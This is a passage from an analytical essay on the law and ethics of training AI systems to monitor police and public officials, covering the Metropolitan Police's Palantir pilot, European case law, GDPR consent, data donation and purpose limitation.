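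In a later study, Eugenia Rho and colleagues (2023) examined officers' first 45 words in stops of Black men. When a stop ended in a search, handcuffing or an arrest, the officer was more likely to have begun with an order and less likely to have explained the reason for the stop. This finding might help trainers, but it doesn't prove that the opening words caused the escalation, because officers may speak differently when they already suspect something.

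What counts as respectful also depends on whom the developers ask. An order that a police trainer considers clear may frighten a driver. *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (2024) describes a project on Los Angeles traffic stops that used interviews and focus groups to bring different views into the design of its models. This shows where people disagree, but the department still has to decide whose view determines the score.

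Police unions have resisted continuous review of footage. Truleo, an American company, sold software that transcribed body-camera audio and flagged unprofessional language. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Seattle's police department had stopped using it after the officers' union objected. Officers have a fair complaint if managers introduced the cameras to record serious incidents and then began scoring every conversation. But departments store far more footage than supervisors can watch, so without software almost nobody would notice an officer who insults people every day. Software could report unit-wide patterns and let a supervisor open an individual officer's footage only after a complaint or a serious flag.

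Camera suppliers also have a commercial interest in the footage. Axon, the largest American supplier, has used contract terms that let it extract parts of a department's footage to improve its products, subject to privacy safeguards, unless the department opts out. The people filmed can't opt out, so footage of a woman in her kitchen after an assault could help train a commercial product without her knowledge.

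### When citizens record

In 2018 Robert Petersen of Arizona published an iPhone shortcut for traffic stops. When a driver says "Siri, I'm being pulled over", the phone dims its screen, sends the driver's location to a chosen contact and starts filming. It then sends the contact a copy of the video, so an officer who seizes or breaks the phone can't destroy the only recording. Köbis and colleagues saw apps like this as a source of training data.

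Later apps do more than help one driver. Eyes Up collected videos of American immigration agents in a public archive. Apple removed the app from its store in October 2025, 404 Media reported. A company can therefore cut off citizens' monitoring of officials, as Twitter once cut off Politwoops.

Such an archive also includes passengers, children, bystanders and the person under arrest, who may least want a permanent record of the encounter. If the archive is public, the police can also run facial recognition on it. Interviewees in *Citizen Perspectives on Necessary Safeguards to the Use of AI* (2023) wanted police to blur the faces of people not under suspicion and to delete irrelevant information quickly. Civic groups could adopt the same rule and blur everyone except the officers before a video leaves the phone.

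Recordings are also a poor sample of police stops. Drivers are more likely to film when they are frightened or already distrust the police, and they may delete a video in which nothing happened. A developer would have many recordings of hostile encounters but few of ordinary ones for comparison. Asking drivers to upload every stop would help, but most would probably forget.

A model that used officers' appearance would have a more basic flaw, because it could judge individual officers by their race. Bocar Ba and colleagues (2021) compared Chicago officers working in similar circumstances and found that Black officers made fewer stops and arrests than white officers, and used force less often. Appearance might therefore improve a model's accuracy. Suppose white officers use force in 3% of encounters and Black officers in 2%. A model that could learn only race from their faces would score every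 white officer as 50% riskier, including one who had never used force, and would underestimate the risk from a violent Black officer. Complaint and force records are fairer and more useful because they can distinguish between individual officers.

### The record, the label or the person scored

A ban on a type of record would be simple to enforce, but it would often protect the wrong people. Banning developers from using stop records would prevent police from using them to target neighbourhoods, but it would also prevent researchers from using them to find biased officers. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the British civil liberties group Liberty, calls for a more flexible approach, with binding rules on what data police can feed into AI systems.

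A ban based on who is scored would miss some harms. A law could forbid risk scores for citizens but allow them for officers because officers carry weapons and exercise public power. But a system can harm people without scoring them, as when it sends more patrols to their street. EU law already bans some predictions about individuals, but not predictions about places. Allowing scores for officers would also leave them exposed to bad labels, which shouldn't decide whether an officer is promoted or a citizen is searched.

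It makes more sense to restrict how arrests and stops are used as labels. An arrest record is fairly reliable evidence that an officer arrested someone, but much weaker evidence of how much crime there is in a neighbourhood. A law could therefore let developers use these records to study what police do, but forbid using them to measure what residents do. It would also need to stop developers from using the records as input features for that purpose, since a model trained to predict burglary reports could still treat an old stop as a sign of danger.

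Victims' records and health records should themselves be banned, at least from systems that score people's risk of future crime. Even if the labels were accurate and the model perfect, using these records would give people a reason not to ask the police for help.

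## Do officials have less claim to privacy than citizens?

Officials use power that other people have entrusted to them. A police officer can search a stranger, and a planning officer can make a landowner rich by approving one application. The people affected often can't refuse or see how the official decided, so somebody has to be able to check. Officials also chose the job, and taxpayers fund their salaries. On this view, an official who claims expenses has no right to hide the receipts from taxpayers.

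This argument is about how officials use their power, so it doesn't justify knowing what a police officer does on her day off, unless that affects her work. Her husband holds no public power, although a corrupt officer might put a bribe in his bank account. The argument is also weaker for junior staff, because a ministry's receptionist can't award a contract. And it holds only if whoever runs the monitoring wants to stop abuses of power rather than get rid of rivals.

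### The Metropolitan Police and Palantir

In October 2025, after a BBC documentary exposed serious failings in the culture of London's Metropolitan Police, the force promised to use data to spot problem behaviour among its own staff. Its deputy commissioner wrote in *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* (Jukes, 2026) that the force had tried and failed several times to combine its staff records. This time it hired Palantir, an American data company, for a pilot.

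Feldman, in *Met could expand Palantir AI use after 'hundreds' identified*, lists sickness, overtime, expenses, building access and public complaints among the records the software analysed. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot*, which examines the force's data protection assessment, reports a total of about 90 data sources covering more than 50,000 people.

In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced the results of a week of action based on the software. It had arrested two officers and suspended two others in cases of alleged serious corruption and crime. It was assessing 98 officers for misconduct because they had allegedly abused the shift-rostering system for personal gain, and had sent about 500 others prevention notices. It was also assessing 42 senior officers for staying away from the office. Its policy requires at least 80% attendance, and some had spent less than 40% of their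 working time in a police building. Twelve officers were under investigation for failing to declare that they were Freemasons, and another 30 received prevention notices over suspected membership.

The force's own figures are less dramatic than Feldman's report that hundreds of officers were facing the sack. They add up to nearly 690 people, if nobody is counted twice, but roughly three-quarters of them had received only a prevention notice. Some of those notices may have been mistakes. One officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley (2026), in *New fears over spread of Palantir’s influence*, that a notice concerned a day of leave the officer had booked for their birthday and then cancelled to sit a work exam. A supervisor could have cleared this up by asking the officer about it.

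### What the software linked, and what it may have learned

Most of these findings didn't require machine learning. The force can find a chief superintendent who rarely comes to work just by matching building entries with shifts and comparing the result with the percentage in its policy. Palantir mainly put the two lists in one place.

Jukes described an "always on" tool for discovering wrongdoing and said the pilot had found 7,000 anomalies, which might be errors or manipulation. In one case, AI analysis of a work phone, combined with another internal dataset, revealed what the force considered an inappropriate relationship between colleagues.

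Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* (2026) goes further and describes a risk score for each officer, with a threshold above which the system alerts the professional standards department. It says the inputs include changes in an officer's finances and complaints, upheld or not. A developer could have trained the score on past cases, as with the American misconduct models built on complaints and use-of-force reports, or chosen the weights by hand. The force said there was evidence that poor standards correlate with high levels of sickness, absence or overtime. That may explain why it chose those inputs, but it doesn't show that anyone trained a model, and none of these accounts describes training on past misconduct.

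Palantir might also have wanted the data for its own models. In March 2026 the force's data protection officer asked what the company would do with the data after the trial, including whether it planned to use it for training. Computer Weekly later asked the force what would happen to the data, but the force declined to answer.

A ban on training with staff records would have protected officers from that second use, but it would not have affected most of the pilot.

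### The officers' objections

The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, called the system "automated suspicion" and warned that it could mistake sickness or an impossible workload for wrongdoing. Its London branch, the Metropolitan Police Federation, also objected to the secrecy. In the *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers*, general secretary Matt Cane said the branch had known about an upgrade to the force's monitoring software, but not that it would include Palantir's AI. He alleged "continuous 24/7 geo-location tracking", advised members to be extremely cautious about carrying work devices off duty, and said the branch would consider legal action.

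The force replied that it was only combining data it already lawfully held, and that the software supported professional judgement rather than replacing it. Jukes told a London Assembly committee that officers were under no "additional surveillance in the workplace".

That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because linking records can reveal things that nobody in the force knew. An officer's manager may know she is often ill on Thursdays, while the payroll office knows she has stopped working overtime and the building system shows her leaving early. Together, these records might suggest a second job, but they could equally suggest chemotherapy.

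The claim about location tracking is harder to assess. The force's April announcement mentions attendance at work but not phone locations. The data protection assessment, however, lists tracking among the project's high-risk features. An officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that staff could face discipline for not logging in to their devices often enough. If so, officers can't easily avoid any tracking that exists by leaving their phones in a locker.

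The force completed its assessment in November 2025, before staff data went into the live system that December. In it, the force acknowledged that the project would process health data, criminal records and information about vulnerable people. Asked whether it would consult the people concerned, it answered "Considered and not required." The data protection officer recommended telling them, but only at the end of March, more than three months after their data went into the system. According to Computer Weekly, the force also admitted in the assessment that it was sharing extra data to give a more "holistic" view, and that the system, which is meant to catch officers who misuse police systems, did not yet have the planned logs of who had accessed it.

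The software has also exposed serious misconduct. James Deller led the force's volunteer officers until it dismissed him in October 2026. Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe* reports that he received intimate images of a woman on his personal phone through WhatsApp's "view once" setting, which makes pictures disappear after they are opened, and photographed them with his work phone. He then sent himself the copies and deleted them from the work phone. The woman may have been unable to know about the copies, so a system that relied on complaints might never have found him.

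### The mayor's block

The force had meanwhile chosen Palantir for a much larger contract to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. Local Government Lawyer's *London Mayor blocks £50m Metropolitan police deal with US tech company Palantir* gives the contract's value as £25.3 million in 2026–27, with an option for another £24.8 million the following year. The staff-monitoring tool would have become part of the new system.

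The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, which oversees the force, blocked the contract on 21 May 2026. Its reasons, according to the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026), were that the force had seriously considered only one supplier and hadn't shown that the deal was good value. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, had also raised concerns about paying firms that act against London's values. Jukes replied that the force had checked the suppliers on an approved government list and found only one that met its needs. He estimated that the system would save £75.5 million over two years, about £25 million more than it would cost.

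The stated reasons did not include officers' privacy. Jukes presumed that the mayor's office was satisfied about data protection because its letter hadn't mentioned it. The original pilot had avoided the office's scrutiny because its published price of £489,999 was just below the £500,000 threshold. A price threshold is a poor safeguard here, because monitoring 50,000 people can be cheap.

In June the mayor's office allowed the pilot to continue for 12 months while the force looked for a long-term supplier, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026). Novara Media's *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract* put the price of the extension at £2 million. Palantir had sued over the blocked contract, and the two sides settled on 14 October. Both withdrew their allegations, and the mayor's office said Palantir was welcome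 to bid again, Koopman (2026) reported in *Khan climbdown*. Jaffer's *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (2026) reported that the pilot was still running on 2 December, when the head of Palantir's British business told an Assembly committee that the pilot focused on "integrity problems" within the force.

### When a government looks for disloyalty

China's "Zero Trust" system went much further into officials' private lives. Köbis and colleagues described how it cross-referenced 150 protected databases, including bank statements, property transfers and private purchases, to calculate the probability that an official was corrupt. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that it also looked for suspicious purchases by officials' relatives and friends. Checking their purchases makes it harder to hide a bribe in a brother's name, but also puts people under suspicion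 because of whom they know.

According to the newspaper, the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. It had run in only 30 counties and cities, and several of them had already switched it off. One researcher on the project suggested that officials were uncomfortable with the technology. A discipline official complained that the system was bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions.

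Local officials may have shut the system down because it threatened them, or because it made accusations that nobody could explain. Outsiders can't tell which, and they can't check whether the 8,721 officials were the most corrupt or just the least protected. A government that controls the bank records, the investigators and the courts can use real evidence of corruption selectively, imprisoning critics who took bribes while ignoring the bribes its allies took.

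A government that can search officials' messages for disloyalty doesn't need evidence of corruption to act against them. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump administration appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to monitor workers' communications, including Microsoft Teams. The managers understood that the team was looking for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence of what the software did. But managers reportedly warned staff to be careful about what they typed, which can silence people whether or not the software exists.

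American courts allow public employers to read work messages for a proper reason. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department examined two months of messages from an officer's work pager to see whether its monthly limit was too low. Many of the messages were personal, and some were sexually explicit. The Supreme Court found the search reasonable because it had a work-related purpose and a limited scope. Investigators had also removed the messages the officer sent off duty. A permanent search of everybody's messages for hostility to the president would have no such purpose or limits.

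### What European courts require

The European Court of Human Rights set out its main test for workplace monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. It recorded his messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The court ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his private life. Under its test, national courts should consider:

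- whether the employer told workers in advance that it might monitor them, and how;
- how much it monitored, for how long, and whether it read the content of messages or only recorded that someone had sent them;
- what reasons it had, with stronger ones needed for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the worker as a result;
- what safeguards the worker had.

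The London pilot looks vulnerable on the first of these, since the force decided not to consult its staff and the Federation says nobody told it about the AI. The pilot's scale and the missing access logs also count against the force. But the force's reasons are strong, because police officers have powers that a sales engineer doesn't, and some of the alleged offences are very serious.

Later rulings give employers more room to monitor staff. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft. In *Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022), it narrowly accepted the dismissal of a salesman based on GPS data from his company car, which he knew was being tracked. The Portuguese court had relied only on the distances he drove, not on where he went. A police force could similarly check whether an officer was at work without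 recording where she went off duty.

The EU's Court of Justice considered the privacy of officials' families in case C-184/20 (2022). Lithuania required many people in publicly funded jobs to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, and published much of this online. The head of an environmental body challenged a finding that he had broken the law by not filing a declaration. The court accepted preventing corruption as a legitimate aim, but held that publishing online information about named partners and relatives, and a list of larger transactions by the person filing the declaration, went further than was strictly necessary. Lithuania argued that its ethics commission lacked the staff to check every declaration, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

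The court also held that a partner's name can be special category data. If a male official's declaration names a man as his partner, readers can infer his sexual orientation, so the name needs the same strict protection as a direct statement. Monitoring software can draw such inferences about thousands of officials at once. A broad reading of the ruling would cover many ordinary records, since an address shared with another man supports the same guess.

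The judges thought the public had a greater interest in the affairs of officials with more senior posts, more administrative power or more control over public money. They also suggested that a declaration could mention a "spouse, cohabitee or partner" without giving a name. Readers could then learn that a minister's partner owns shares in a construction company, while the ethics commission could keep the partner's name on file.

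### When citizens name officials

The power argument seems strongest when citizens monitor officials, because the officials usually have more power. In August 2025 Politico reported that Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, and a group of volunteers had used AI to identify at least 20 masked US immigration officers. The software generated a likely picture of each officer's whole face from the visible part, and the volunteers ran that picture through a face search engine and checked the matches against other sources.

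This method can identify the wrong person, because the software fills in a plausible nose and mouth without any image of what is under the mask. In January 2026 a masked immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and people used AI to "unmask" him from videos. A false name soon spread online, and strangers accused at least two men with that name, including the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Volunteer checks reduce this danger, but anyone can skip them.

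Supporters of masks argue that officers and their families face threats when people publish officers' names. That is a good reason to protect an officer's home, but a weak reason to stop people from identifying him during an arrest. Someone who wants to complain needs to know which officer was involved. A large, unique number on the uniform would be enough, and more reliable than an AI-generated face.

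American laws that shield officials' addresses reflect a similar distinction. In 2020 a lawyer went to the home of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, and killed her son Daniel. New Jersey then passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that websites and companies stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers. A 2022 federal law gives federal judges similar protection.

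But an address is sometimes relevant to an official's work. Charles Kratovil, a journalist, found that the police director of New Brunswick, New Jersey, lived in Cape May, about two hours' drive away. When Kratovil revealed the address at a council meeting, the director invoked Daniel's Law. In 2025 the state's supreme court ruled that Kratovil could report the town but not the street and house number. This seems right, because the town was enough to raise the question of whether a police director can do his job from that far away.

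### Separating the office from the person

One possible rule from these cases is that monitoring systems may use data about how officials do their jobs, but not data about them as people. It would allow expense claims, duty rosters, contract approvals and use-of-force records, but exclude sickness records, off-duty locations, family photographs and movements exposed by fitness apps. The rule would have let the Metropolitan Police find its absent superintendents, since building entries show whether they were doing their jobs. It would have ruled out treating illness as a sign of misconduct, which would also protect disabled officers from higher risk scores.

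Whether a message is private should depend on its subject, not on who owns the device, because officials do public business on private phones and write to their children on work ones. The Jewish Chronicle's *Sadiq Khan’s texts and emails to be searched* (2026) reported that the mayor faced a search of his messages during Palantir's lawsuit. His messages about the blocked contract concern his office, including any he wrote on his own phone. A federal worker who jokes about the president in Microsoft Teams is still writing something personal.

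If the force hadn't been able to routinely scan private pictures on work phones, it might have missed Deller. It could still forbid private use of the camera and look for unusual file transfers, then open the files only when it had specific grounds. That would catch fewer people than reading everything, but it would also protect the privacy of thousands of officers and the people who write to them.

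Freemasonry is harder to classify because membership is part of an officer's private life but can matter to their work when they investigate a fellow member. Requiring officers to declare membership is a fairer way to handle this conflict than using software to infer it from phone records, because officers then know what the force has learned about them and can correct any errors.

Bribes are the hardest case for the rule, because they usually end up in private accounts. If investigators could never look there, corrupt officials would be safe as long as their paperwork was in order. But investigators don't need continuous access to every official's bank statements. Senior officials and those who control public money could declare their assets and their partners' assets to an independent body, which would keep the details confidential. If an official's declared income couldn't explain a new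 house, investigators could ask a court for that official's bank records.

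## Can consent make a trace usable?

An investigator may need a court order to get an official's bank statements, unless the official agrees to hand them over. Consent often makes this kind of difference, so a trace may seem to stop being off limits once the person who left it consents.

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains these conditions in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The conditions are easier to meet when someone signs up for a newsletter than when their data is used to train a model.

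For consent to be informed, a person must at least know who will use which of her data, and for what. A developer can tell her that her location history will help train a model to find bribery, but not which patterns the model will find, because the training is meant to discover them. If officials who visit pawnshops turn out to be more likely to take bribes, she has helped put pawnshop customers under suspicion, perhaps including herself.

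Consent must also be specific, and the Board usually considers "future research" too vague a purpose. An organisation has to ask again if its use of the data changes considerably. A ministry that trained a model on volunteers' data to find bribery couldn't rely on the same consent to look for staff who talk to newspapers. When scientists can't specify a project's purposes at the start, people may consent to an area of research instead. But the Board limits this to projects that follow the methodological and ethical standards of their field, so an agency could hardly use it for a tool that flags people.

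Withdrawal is the hardest part of consent to apply to AI training. When someone withdraws consent, the organisation must stop using her data and delete them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Its earlier use of the data remains lawful. These rules work well for a mailing list, but deleting her record doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it, so withdrawing may protect her only from the next round of training.

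One proposed remedy is dynamic consent, which medical researchers developed to let people choose between uses, see what is happening to their data and change their minds. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) reports a test of one version on Swiss residents who had been asking a chatbot about upcoming ballots. A dashboard let them decide how much of their conversations to share for training, for what purposes and for how long. People felt somewhat more in control with the dashboard but were no more likely to donate their conversations, and many used it to restrict later uses. Such a dashboard handles unforeseen uses fairly well, but not withdrawal after training.

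### When an authority or an employer asks

According to the Board, public authorities can rarely rely on consent, because people usually have no realistic alternative to accepting an authority's terms. There are exceptions. For example, a landowner who needs permits from her town and her province can freely agree to let them merge her files if both will process her applications even if she refuses. Her choice would be much less free if the town hinted that refusing would delay her permit.

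A separate EU directive covers police use of personal data, and its recitals are stricter. When the police can order someone to comply, her consent should not be the legal ground for using her data, because she has no genuine choice. People may still agree to particular measures, such as a DNA test or an electronic tag, but only if national law allows it.

In 2019, police forces in England and Wales began using standard forms that asked complainants in rape cases to let officers search their phones, and warned that refusing might end the investigation. The Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, found in 2020 that consent was an unsuitable basis for such searches, and police chiefs withdrew the forms that summer. A woman who has to choose between her privacy and her attacker's prosecution has not freely agreed to the search, let alone to any later use of her messages to train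 an AI system.

Employers face a similar difficulty. The Board doubts that staff can refuse workplace cameras without fearing the consequences, and the Greek regulator has concluded that employees' consent cannot count as free, according to JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis*. AKD's *Litigation Chamber rules on validity of employee consent under GDPR* describes a rare exception, in which a Belgian hospital deducted trade union fees from staff who had agreed to it. The Belgian regulator accepted their consent because the hospital gained nothing and the staff lost nothing by refusing. An employer looking for misconduct does stand to gain, and an officer who refuses may look guilty.

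An employer can still monitor its staff without valid consent, because the GDPR offers five other legal grounds, including legal duties and tasks in the public interest. A police force doesn't need its officers to agree before it combines their records, so an officer who complains only that nobody asked his permission has a weak case. He would have a stronger one if he argued that the force didn't warn him or collected more data than it needed, which is closer to what the judges asked in *Bărbulescu*. When citizens' consent is invalid, the state also has to rely on a law that a parliament can debate, which probably protects them better than consent that few would dare to refuse.

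### How people donate their data

A university or a civic group usually has no such power over people. Köbis and colleagues suggested that citizens could donate copies of their data to bottom-up anti-corruption tools, such as movement data that reveal flaws in public infrastructure. If phone data show that everyone drives slowly along a newly rebuilt road, the contractor may have cheated, and an official may have allowed it.

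Data donation relies on people's right under the GDPR to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. The major platforms meet this duty with "data download packages", as *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) explains. The donor asks the platform for a package, chooses the period it should cover, and waits for it to arrive. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that more people dropped out when researchers asked for longer Facebook and Instagram histories, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver them.

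Software such as Port, an open-source tool, then filters the package on the donor's own computer. It extracts only the items that a study needs and shows them to the donor, who can delete any she does not want to share. The researchers decide how much to extract. A presentation by the LISS panel (2026), a Dutch survey panel, contrasted taking one item, such as daily step counts, with taking everything except identifying information "for future use". The second choice is hard to reconcile with specific consent.

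The donor transfers data only after this. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), a study of TikTok users, the donation site also removed private messages and IP addresses before accepting the data.

Many people who agree to donate never manage it. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked 913 German Facebook users for two packages each. 725 said they were willing, and 345 (38% of those asked) donated at least one. Most of those who explained why they failed blamed technical problems. Even 38% is probably high, because the participants already had research tracking software on their devices. Wedel and Ohme (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, offered 2,318 German users €5 for a first donation, and 297 (12.8%) donated. In the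 Swiss chatbot experiment, 91.7% of 205 people agreed, but they only had to share a conversation they had just had, not fetch an archive from a platform.

Donors also differ from other people. Bruns (2026), in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, summarised a talk by Ernesto de León about a representative Dutch panel in which about 500 of 4,600 people donated their data. The donors had more education, better digital skills and more trust in science. The patterns de León's team examined, such as who reads news online, were often similar among donors and in the whole panel, but some reversed direction.

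That is reassuring for research on news habits, but less so for research on corruption, because people may refuse to donate their data if they have paid bribes, which is usually a crime too. Suppose 200 of a licensing office's 1,000 clients pay bribes, and 5% of the payers donate their data, compared with 15% of everyone else. The tool receives records from 10 payers and 120 others, so bribery appears in under 8% of them instead of 20%. Another office with just as much bribery, but where payers weren't afraid to donate, would look more than twice as bad. A developer can't correct for this without knowing how many payers refused.

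The road example avoids much of this problem, since drivers have no reason to hide a pothole. But if most donors are well educated and good with computers, bad roads in poorer districts could go unnoticed.

Donors may also misjudge what their data reveal. In Wedel and Ohme's first round, 13.5% of donors deleted something before sending it, most often searches, comments and lists of contacts. Nobody deleted their TikTok viewing history, probably because it contained only times and links, which disclose little at first glance. But a developer can open the links, and hundreds of videos may reveal more about someone's politics than their comments do. The researchers doubted that anyone could give truly informed consent to handing over so much data, even after reviewing it.

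### Other people's data

Donors can consent only for themselves, but their archives also contain other people's messages, names and photographs. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Dona that addresses this by keeping the text of messages in the donor's browser and sending researchers only details such as their timing and length. Zhao and colleagues point out that removing the content can remove what a study is trying to measure. The details Dona sends are enough to study how evenly two people share a conversation, but not to find the message in which an inspector asks for money.

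An anti-corruption group would want an inspector's incriminating message, but the inspector would never agree to share it. Requiring his consent would let him veto the evidence against him. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in *Buivids* (2019), after a man filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. The court held that data protection law covered the video even though the officers were on duty, but that an exception for journalism, which doesn't depend on the officers' consent, might apply. A bystander in the same video would have a better claim to be left out, because nobody needs his face to check what the police did.

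The Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how many other people's data one person's consent can expose. In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a Facebook app to give people a personality test, and supplied the results to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people used the app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million people, or roughly 320 for each person who had consented. The FTC found that the app had misled even those who consented by falsely promising not to collect their names.

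Kogan's model used the test answers as labels to learn which Facebook likes went with which personalities. He then ran it on friends who had never taken the test. Even if Facebook had blocked the app from collecting friends' data, the volunteers would have supplied enough examples to train a model that could score anyone whose likes somebody obtained later. A person's consent to help train a model therefore doesn't cover the other people it will score.

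### What people accept in an app

Many of the location trails that brokers sell begin with somebody tapping "allow". The Board gives the example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless users switch on GPS and let the company use their data for advertising. Neither is necessary for editing photos, so their consent isn't freely given. Norway's regulator fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 on similar grounds. Grindr had made users accept its whole privacy policy and had shared their data, including their locations, with advertising companies. Simply being a Grindr user suggests a person's sexual orientation.

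In the United States, the FTC brought several cases against location brokers in 2024. It alleged that X-Mode had not told users of its own apps that it would sell their locations to government contractors for national security purposes. It accused Gravy Analytics of continuing to use location data after learning that people hadn't given informed consent, and Mobilewalla of collecting location data from online advertising auctions without properly verifying consent. All three companies settled, so no court tested the allegations.

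European rules make it hard to pass consent down such a chain. According to the Board, the original request must name every organisation that wants to rely on the consent. A weather app that planned to supply a police contractor with training data would have to say so before anyone tapped "allow". Many users would then refuse, though others wouldn't notice the disclosure. Wildemann and Ambach cite an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days.

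### Groups, trusts and people who refuse

Because one person's data can expose others, some communities want to decide together whether to share it. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a diabetes study. The researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples. Findings about the tribe's origins affected members who had given no blood, so researchers have good reason to seek a community's approval as well as each participant's.

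A union or staff council is the obvious group to consent on behalf of officials. German works councils can block technology that monitors employees until the employer reaches an agreement with them, and they can bargain over details that no single employee could negotiate, such as whether sickness records are included. But a union may also shield its members from public scrutiny. Seattle's police department dropped its software for reviewing body-camera audio after the officers' union objected, and the people those officers had stopped had no say in the decision.

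Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed data trusts in 2019. People would place their data rights in a trust, and trustees with a legal duty to act in their interests would negotiate with anyone who wanted the data. Trustees could turn down a new use that an individual donor would never have heard about. But they could represent only their own members, and a model trained on one trust's data could still score everyone else.

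Under an opt-out, an organisation uses everyone's data except that of people who object. England's health service lets patients keep their confidential records out of research and planning. More than a million people opted out in one month in 2021, amid publicity about a new collection of family doctors' records. Opt-outs usually leave fewer gaps in the data than donation does. But silence isn't consent under the GDPR, so an agency that relies on an opt-out needs another legal ground for using the data.

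Another obvious objection to any right to refuse is that guilty people will use it. Suppose a ministry lets its 1,000 officials opt out of monitoring. Fifty of them take bribes, and 40 of those opt out, along with 95 honest colleagues. The system can then catch at most 10 of the 50. The ministry might reasonably suspect everyone who opted out, since about 30% of them are corrupt, compared with 5% of the whole staff. But then 95 honest officials come under suspicion for using a right, and officials who stayed in to avoid suspicion haven't consented freely.

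For this reason, consent shouldn't decide whom an agency may investigate. Tax inspectors don't ask permission, and officials who control public money shouldn't be able to refuse an audit. Refusing to supply training data is different, because a developer needs enough varied examples but rarely any particular person's. An official could keep her records out of training and still face the same checks as everyone else. Refusal becomes a problem only when many people refuse for the same reason, as the frightened clients of the licensing office did, because the model then has too few cases like theirs to learn from.

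## May data collected for one purpose train a system for another?

An agency can train a model without asking for consent by using records that somebody already holds for another reason. A transport authority, for example, stores records of smart-card journeys to charge the right fares. It could use the same records to train a model that predicts crowded trains, or one that helps police find drug couriers.

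Whether data collected for one purpose may train a system for another depends on the principle of purpose limitation, which rules out a new purpose only if it is incompatible with the original one. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, wrote in 2013 that compatibility depends on the circumstances of each case.

Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* summarises the five factors the GDPR names to consider. They are the link between the two purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data (including what people would reasonably expect), the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

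The crowding model would pass easily. Passengers expect a transport authority to plan its trains, nobody suffers if the forecast is wrong, and the authority can remove the card numbers. The drug model would do badly on almost every factor. It has nothing to do with fares, passengers wouldn't expect it, and a wrong flag could lead to a search.

An organisation can reuse data without passing the test if the people concerned consent, or if a law allows the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect aims such as preventing crime. France passed such a law for its tax experiment with public posts. Purpose limitation therefore often requires governments to legislate before they reuse data, rather than banning the reuse. That still has some value, because a parliament has to debate the law and a court can strike it down.

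Britain has made reuse easier. Its version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), now has an article on new purposes, with similar factors for judging whether they are compatible with the original one. Since February 2026, uses necessary for detecting or preventing crime, among others, have automatically counted as compatible. The argument would then be about whether training the drug model was "necessary", and passengers' expectations would matter much less.

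### When training counts as research

The GDPR presumes that using data for scientific research or statistics is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. DPO Centre's *Article 89* reproduces the conditions, which require safeguards, especially using no more personal data than the project needs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, wrote in 2020 that the presumption also covers data collected commercially, but that this flexibility assumes researchers work within an ethical framework.

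Agencies have an incentive to call training "research", as Britain's Ministry of Justice did with its homicide project. The GDPR's recitals limit this for statistics by barring anyone from using the results to support decisions about a particular person. A study of which permit offices have the most irregularities could meet that condition, but a model that flags named officials could not.

The EU is negotiating the GDPR's first definition of scientific research, which might later appear in other EU laws (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). A draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, required independence, a contribution to the public interest, a systematic and ethical method, and results that others can verify. A police force building a secret tool for its own use would struggle to meet the requirements for independence and verifiable results.

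Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* argues that the definition should depend on the methods used, not on the expected practical application. The association mainly wants to protect basic research, but its approach would also stop an agency from claiming the exception just because its model might be useful.

### The separate rules for police

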